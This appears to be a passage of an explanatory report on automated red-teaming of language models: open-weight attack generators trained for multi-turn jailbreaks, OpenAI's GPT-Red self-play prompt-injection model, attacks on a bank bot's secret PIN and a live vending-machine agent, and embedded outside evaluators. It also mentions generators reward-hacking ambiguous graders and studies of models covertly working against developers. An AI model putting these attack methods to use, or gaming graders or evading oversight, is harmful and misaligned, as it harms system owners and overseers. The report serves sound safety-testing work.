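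Tests of hacking ability support the same conclusion. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on short cyber tasks and long simulated attacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). One of the long attacks has 32 steps across a company network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

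GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks. On the long attack, it kept pace with that model up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far overall as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's V4-Pro dropped more, from comparable to Opus 4.5 on the short tasks to below Sonnet 4.5, a less capable Anthropic model, on the long attack.

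AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. Breaking into a network also differs from persuading a chatbot. Even so, a tester who picks a base model based on short benchmark questions may find that it performs worse than expected by the twelfth turn of a conversation.

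### Training open models for longer attacks

Several groups have trained small open models for conversations, mostly by breaking the problem into easier parts.

Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained the generator on single messages, where it learned to overcome its own refusals and write an effective prompt. They then trained the resulting model on conversations, where it learned to escalate over several turns and respond to what the target wrote. This is similar to training against increasingly resistant targets, except that the task gets longer.

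*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) describes DialTree, a method that searches over whole conversations. At each turn, the generator reads the goal and the conversation so far, writes out its reasoning, and writes the next message. The researchers first fine-tuned it on example conversations that included such reasoning, partly to loosen its safety training and to teach it this format. They then trained it with RL, in which it tries several continuations from each point, so the conversation branches like a tree.

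A five-turn conversation with four possible messages at each turn has 1,024 possible paths ($4^5$), before counting differences in the target's replies. To limit the number of paths, DialTree drops malformed and off-topic branches at each turn. It stops when the target complies or the conversation reaches a set length.

Searching this way helps a weak model because the generator doesn't have to plan the whole conversation in advance. It can make a poor choice on one branch and a good one on another, and training reinforces the good one. But the search needs many more replies from the target, so it suits open targets better than closed ones.

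*RedTWIZ* (2025) keeps an ordinary generator, Llama 3.1 8B with written instructions, and trains a separate policy to steer it. The policy first learns to reproduce what the generator would have written, so that steering starts from normal behaviour. *RedTWIZ* then improves the policy with offline RL, which uses recorded conversations rather than live ones. The recordings came from tests against Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Haiku, a small closed model from Anthropic.

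Offline training could suit an outside tester, who pays the closed provider once for the conversations and can reuse them in any number of training runs. But the conversations contain only what the unsteered generator tried. If it never found a good approach to the bank's bot, the policy has no example of one to learn from.

These projects show that small open models can be trained to hold an adversarial conversation. They provide less evidence about the strongest targets, because GPT-4.1 was more than a year old when Bullwinkel and colleagues published their study, and both models that supplied the RedTWIZ conversations date from 2024.

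Tests of agents have reached newer closed models with even smaller generators, as in the prompt-injection studies by Chen and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues. These tests demanded less of the generator than tool use might suggest, because it wrote a piece of text in advance and the agent came across it while working. The target did the complicated part by reading the text, choosing tools and carrying out the steps. A small model can learn to write one good paragraph through repeated attempts. Holding a conversation in which each message depends on the last reply is harder to learn this way, because the generator keeps meeting situations that it did not meet in training.

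### Whether training makes up for lower ability

One way to judge the value of training is to ask how much extra ability would have produced the same gain. The capability-gap formula gives a rough answer. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that Bullwinkel and colleagues used succeeded against GPT-4.1 with 23.3% of its single messages, and afterwards with 79.1%. In logits, that is a rise from −1.19 to 1.33, or 2.52. Dividing by 1.73 gives the equivalent change in $d$:

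$$\frac{1.33 - (-1.19)}{1.73} \approx 1.46$$

For a generator that scores 0.62 on MMLU-Pro, the gain from training is equivalent to raising that score to about 0.88. By this conversion, training helped more than replacing a fairly weak model with a strong one would. The conversion is loose because the formula comes from other goals and targets, and from up to 25 attempts instead of one. It also assumes that GPT-4.1 resembles the median target. But the gain is so large that it would still be substantial under a less generous conversion.

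In the NVIDIA study by Padmakumar and colleagues, the same calculation gives a much smaller gain for unfamiliar goals. The generator's improvement on practised goals was equivalent to a rise from 0.62 to about 0.87, but its improvement on unseen goals was equivalent to a rise to only 0.68. Training seems to improve a weak model mainly on the goals it practised, whereas a more capable model would also be better at unfamiliar ones.

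Very small generators sometimes beat much larger targets. Lee and colleagues' small GPT-2 drew toxic replies from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 about half the time, which suggests that general ability alone doesn't decide the outcome. However, the task was to draw out toxic text of any kind, which needs neither expert knowledge nor a plan. Training also doesn't always help this much, as the *Atoxia* results on open targets showed.

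A more capable starting model still has an advantage after training. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 against the same target with the same method:

| Generator | ASR before training (%) | ASR after training (%) | Odds of success before | Odds of success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.8 | 72.5 | 0.19 | 2.64 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.3 | 79.1 | 0.30 | 3.78 |

The larger model's odds of success were 1.6 times the smaller one's before training and 1.4 times afterwards. Training improved both models far more than doubling the size did, but the larger one stayed ahead. Two models and one target are too few to establish a general rule. If the pattern holds more widely, the benefits of training and ability add up, and a tester should train the most capable model the budget allows.

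A better test would be to train all 22 of Panfilov and colleagues' generators in the same way and fit the formula again. If training raised only the constant, weak generators would succeed more often but still trail strong ones by as much as before. If it also lowered the 1.73, the capability gap would matter less for trained generators than for prompted ones. The Qwen2.5 comparison may reflect a small change of the second kind, though the difference between 1.6 and 1.4 could easily be chance.

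More attempts can also make up for some weakness, and open models are cheap enough to make this attractive. AISI puts the cost of a long cyber run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. If all attempts were independent, a generator that meets 5% of goals within 25 attempts would meet 31% within about 180. In practice, extra attempts help less than this, because a weak generator tends to repeat itself and some goals may need an approach it never produces.

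The evidence so far suggests that training can make up for a large gap in ability when the tester knows what failure to look for, can practise against the target or something close to it, and needs only one message or a short exchange. The bank's PIN example meets these conditions, but an open-ended search for unknown weaknesses does not, nor does a test in which the generator has to understand a complicated system as it goes along. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI avoided the problem by starting its own red-team model from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time.

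### How far open models lag in 2026

The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones on general benchmarks. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares them on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Between January and May 2026, the leading open models trailed by four months on average, slightly more than the three months their research group, Epoch AI, found in October 2025. The average gap was 8 ECI points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

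Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5.5 came out three days later and scored 158.2. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 the previous November. Edwards and Emberson think the true gap is probably larger, because companies keep some of their best models to themselves. A developer using an open generator to test an unreleased model therefore faces a wider gap than a customer testing a released one.

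On cyber tasks the lag is somewhat longer, and the estimates vary:

| Open models | Measure | Lag behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI's short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI's long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
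| Models that fit on one gaming processor, August 2025 | Several general benchmarks | 6 to 12 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its July 2026 figure of 4 to 7 months suggested that open models were catching up. The later result listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* makes that less certain, although the two organisations use different tests. AISI also limits its conclusions to cyber ability. Writing a persuasive message to a bank's bot is a different skill, so AISI's figure is at best an indirect guide to how good an open model would be as a generator.

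A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability when closed models improve suddenly. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warns that its lag figures don't predict whether open models will repeat them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and concluded that it probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models. AISI and CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, and The Decoder reported that it did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

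Most testers can't train the open models that set these records. The generators in recent studies had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and the leading open models are many times larger, so Epoch AI's estimate for smaller models is more relevant. In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025), Epoch AI found that a single top gaming processor, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It adds that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. Training also takes more memory than running a model, even with LoRA, so testers can't train the largest models their hardware can run.

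The ECI scores fit this estimate. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which is based on a 35-billion-parameter model, scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 ten months earlier. When Qwen 3.5 Flash was released, it was almost 12 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leading closed model, while the best open model was about 8 points behind. But Qwen 3.5 Flash was only about one point behind Qwen 3.5 Plus, which is based on a model more than ten times its size. A tester may therefore lose less by choosing a small model than an old one. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran some of their main experiments in 2026 on Qwen2.5, a family from September 2024.

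The lag also depends on which closed model the tester targets. GPT-4.1 scores 137.6 on the ECI, about 7 points below Qwen 3.5 Flash. If the bank's bot still runs on GPT-4.1, a recent mid-sized open model may be more capable than the bot's model. If the bank moves the bot to a leading closed model, the same generator becomes the weaker of the two, and its success rate will probably fall even if the bot's instructions haven't changed.

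## What a developer can do with its own closed model

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it had trained to write prompt injections against its own systems. It started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much compute as it uses for the reinforcement learning stage of a production GPT-5 model. An outsider can copy parts of the method, but not the starting model or the scale.

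OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described using RL to red-team the company's browser agent. OpenAI also used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training several models before GPT-5.6.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI used self-play, in which generator and target train against each other, as in SEAS. A round of training works like this:

1. The program picks an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code, and one of several target models to carry it out.
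2. It picks a place where a stranger's text could reach the target, such as an email or a web page, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the target leak invented private data.
3. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the target and submits a final version.
4. The program checks that the submission is valid. An invalid one earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the text, and the target carries on with its task.
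6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The target earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the task.
7. RL updates both models.

The target has to finish its task because it could otherwise learn to ignore all outside text, which would make it safe and useless.

At step 3, GPT-Red receives the target's whole run, often with the token probabilities, along with feedback from judges. It can also write code that tests many variants at once. OpenAI limits the number of queries and doesn't give GPT-Red the target's gradients, so it has the same middle level of access that AdvPrompter had to open models. Outsiders rarely get that level of access to a closed model.

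The *GPT-Red* paper reports a separate test of how much revising drafts helps. A frozen helpful-only model attacked a GPT-5-series model either with independent attempts or with the same number of queries in sequence, reading each result before making the next query. The sequential attacks succeeded more often, and their lead grew with the number of queries. Outsiders can use the same procedure with an open-weight model as the attacker.

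OpenAI also had a large supply of realistic tasks. It let GPT-Red edit one piece of what the target reads in the environments where OpenAI trains its models to browse, code and handle email. An outside team has to build or borrow simulations of such tools. In one family of tasks, which closely resembles the bank example, the target's instructions include a PIN that it must never reveal, and a program checks whether the target revealed it.

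### What counts as a valid attack

A generator can score well by changing something a real attacker couldn't. OpenAI therefore lets GPT-Red edit only a single tool result or a few unprivileged files. Programs and model judges reject submissions that break these limits, and some tasks also restrict the length or format.

The program also rejects jailbreak prompts that already contain the harmful content and only ask for a translation or similar change, since the reply would give the user no new information. It rejects jailbreak prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation with a user as well.

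The OpenAI team read examples and judged these checks highly effective, but it reports no error rate. Some reward hacking got past the checks, at least in the smaller experiments. The paper describes prompts that succeeded because the target's instructions or the grader's rules were ambiguous, and says its trained generators commonly produced them. A person would probably not count all of these as security failures.

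### Why OpenAI used many targets

In early trials with a single target, the generator often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many targets, each robust to different attacks, it did better by probing each one for its weaknesses. To check this, OpenAI trained a generator against nine frozen targets, then replayed the attacks it had found for one target on the other eight. The attacks were often less effective there, which suggests that the generator had tailored them to the original target.

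OpenAI also tried training only the generator while keeping the targets fixed. These generators worked mainly against the models they were trained on and were more prone to mode collapse. Tava's small experiment had suggested the same, which is a problem for outsiders who train against a closed model. They can partly address it by training against several different open models, which they can do without anyone's permission.

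In self-play, the target also starts out beatable and becomes harder to beat as the generator improves. Yin and colleagues had to build that progression by hand. A developer gets much of it automatically, and can add its older models and unfinished versions of new ones as targets.

### How GPT-Red compared with people and with GPT-5.5

OpenAI's main comparison used scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest held in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, without any attack training, roughly matched the human contestants when it wrote a single attack and couldn't query the target. It did considerably better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. According to the announcement, also titled *GPT-Red*, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

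OpenAI ran its models on an internal copy of the contest, so the conditions for people and models may have differed. The team also cautions that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never produce.

In a second test, the generators attacked a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini, using ten data-theft tasks that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. They could choose the order of the tasks and apply lessons from one to the next. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy tasks but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. The test was small, with ten tasks and three runs per generator, but it suggests that training helps most when the obvious attacks have failed.

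The test most like an outsider's job targeted an AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that ran a vending-machine business in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and practised on a simulation before attacking the live agent. It met all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 to sell at that price, and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses. The result covers only one system, but it shows that practice on a good simulation can be enough to attack a live agent successfully.

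These comparisons help show which of the developer's advantages an outsider can also get. Anyone with a budget and the target owner's consent can gain from query access, and an outsider can train an open-weight model, though at a smaller scale. GPT-Red and the untrained baseline both come from GPT-5.5, so the experiments don't test the effect of the starting model. The capability-gap results for prompted models suggest that starting from a weaker model reduces performance, but OpenAI included no open-weight generator, so the results don't show how far a well-trained Qwen would fall behind.

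### GPT-5.6 after training on GPT-Red's prompts

OpenAI then put GPT-Red's attacks into the RL training of GPT-5.6. The results depend heavily on the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| New attacks by GPT-Red on the contest scenarios | ASR below 4% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections, placed in the conversation itself (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.05% succeed |
| Attacks written by people in the contest | None succeed, after OpenAI corrected one grading error |
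| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole domain (agentic coding) held out of training | GPT-5.6 resists between just over 50% and 89% |

The last row is the hardest test because OpenAI trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. Errors in the labels and grading also keep some scores below 100%. For the contest, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that surround the model in its products, so real attackers would probably succeed less often than the contestants did.

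A rate just below 4% is an average over attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once up to about 34% of the time ($1 - 0.96^{10}$). OpenAI reports that the model's general ability didn't decline and that it hadn't simply learned to refuse legitimate requests.

The larger difficulty is that GPT-Red wrote both the training attacks and the new attacks in the contest test. A model can become very good at resisting one generator's attacks while remaining vulnerable to attacks from others. The human attacks are some evidence that this didn't happen here, but they were written in 2025 for older models.

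Yin and colleagues provide the closest thing to an outside check on OpenAI's figures. Their small Qwen succeeded within ten attempts on nearly all test cases against GPT-5.6-Luna and almost half against GPT-5.6-Terra. The two sets of results can both be right, because Luna and Terra are less robust than Sol, the environments were different, and the generator had trained directly against GPT models. But a customer who read only OpenAI's figures and then built an agent on Luna would have badly misjudged the risk.

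GPT-Red's developers acknowledge that it has had less training on long conversations, images and jailbreaks than on other prompt injections. Its results therefore don't show how well self-play works in those three areas.

### Outsider and developer compared

| | Outside tester with an open-weight generator | Developer with its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | In recent studies, usually 1.5 to 14 billion parameters | The developer's best model; GPT-5.5 for GPT-Red |
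| Refusals | The tester has to train past them or choose a model with few | The developer can use a helpful-only version |
| Access to the target | Usually text replies from a released model, at a price per query | Full runs, often with token probabilities, from released and unreleased models |
| Compute | 4 to 16 data-centre processors in the studies described earlier | Similar to the RL stage of a production model |
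| Independence | The tester chooses the goals, the judge and what to report | The developer assesses its own product |
| Reproducibility | Others can rerun the test if the team shares the weights or the training code | Outsiders can't run the generator |
| Freedom to publish | Limited by the licence, the target's terms and the danger of the prompts | The developer decides |

OpenAI sensibly keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't use it, but this means no one outside the company can verify the 0.05% figure.

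### The case for an open-weight generator

Independent testing matters even when a developer is honest, because the developer chooses which failures to look for, how strict the judge should be and when the results are good enough to release a model. At a 2024 workshop described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence criticised how "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". An outside team with its own prompt generator can test for something the developer overlooked, such as worse service for customers with foreign names, without asking the developer for a special model.

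An open-weight generator can also be kept unchanged to compare different systems. If the bank wants to compare bots from three suppliers, it can give each bot the same instructions and PIN, then test all three with the same generator, judge and number of attempts. The bank can't use GPT-Red for this, and OpenAI has published results only for systems that it built or ran in its office.

A tester can use exactly the same weights in next year's test as in this year's, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. OpenAI warns that this also helps attackers, since it can't revoke access or add safeguards once the model is out.

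The bank would still have to make the comparison fair. If the generator practised on one supplier's older model, it may do better against that supplier's bot just because the two models are related. In OpenAI's replay test across nine targets, attacks tailored to one model often did worse on others. A fairer design trains a fresh copy of the generator against each bot, with the same number of queries, and then compares the trained copies. This keeps the training procedure the same for every bot, rather than the prompts, but it costs more.

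Any fixed test also becomes less accurate once suppliers know which generator the bank uses. They can train on its output, and the success rate will then fall faster than the real risk. The bank could keep some goals secret and periodically retrain the generator, while keeping the old version to measure changes.

### The case against relying on one

The strongest objection is that a weak generator gives false reassurance. GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder data-theft tasks even though it is a leading model and had good tools. An untrained small model would almost certainly have stalled earlier, and it's unclear how much training would have helped.

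Successful attacks don't have this problem, so open-weight generators are much better at showing that a system has a flaw than at showing it has none. Someone who needs evidence that a system has no flaws, such as a regulator deciding whether a model is fit for release, should also want tests with the developer's strongest generator, preferably with an outsider choosing the goals and checking the results.

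An outsider who sees only a model's replies also can't tell whether training rewarded bad behaviour or whether the company ignored warnings from its own monitors, however good the prompt generator is. Results from prompts may not carry over to real use either. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative outside the specific settings of a test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

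### Giving outsiders a less restricted model

Developers can narrow the gap by giving selected testers better access than the public gets. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. Each tester was a leading developer with strong models of its own, but also a competitor of the company it tested.

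Independent evaluators have had similar access. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses advanced models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning as well as the final version. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. The extra access therefore left METR less free to publish than a tester with a downloaded Qwen model would have been.

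A helpful-only or less guarded model could write red-team prompts as well as be a target for them. If OpenAI let an evaluator prompt such a version of its newest model, the evaluator would have a strong attacker that doesn't refuse, without training one. In OpenAI's own experiments, a frozen helpful-only model worked to some extent as an attacker, but defenders trained against a frozen attacker were less robust than those trained through self-play.

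Tuning access would go further by letting an outside team train a generator from a leading model and choose the reward itself. Evaluators have wanted this access since at least 2023, when OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 said that the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, would need to do its own fine-tuning before it could reliably judge the model's risky abilities. The developer would have to host a model deliberately trained in harmful skills and let outsiders control what it learns, which may explain why public examples are hard to find.

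### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a commitment to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

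Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic said this was not true of all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings,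 but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

Three weeks later, METR delivered its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, so it isn't a red-team test. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

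On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors. Their assignments are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

| Company and evaluator | Assignment | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risk assessments with employee-like access | First report published, with heavy redactions |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Under way in October; Anthropic must approve publication |
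| Anthropic: Faculty, part of Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | At an early stage in October |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two reports planned |
| OpenAI: METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | Agreed; a broader test of monitoring still under negotiation |
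| OpenAI: Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks planned, with a longer follow-up intended for early 2027 |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Agreed; findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The assessors get material that no customer sees. OpenAI's list, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, depending on the assignment. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

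Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

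In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. On the evidence so far, the critics are right about the pledge, because a few months' access to an agreed list of materials and people is less than an employee has.

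Financial ties also complicate evaluators' independence. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and already runs a joint business group with the firm. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

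In the published descriptions of OpenAI's four assignments, no assessor gets to train an adversarial generator from a company model or run GPT-Red with the assessor's own goals and judge. This is the most important omission for red teaming. Letting assessors run GPT-Red that way would only modestly extend what OpenAI already allows, because they could work on the company's premises and the weights would never leave. It would also give outsiders their first independent check of the results for GPT-5.6.
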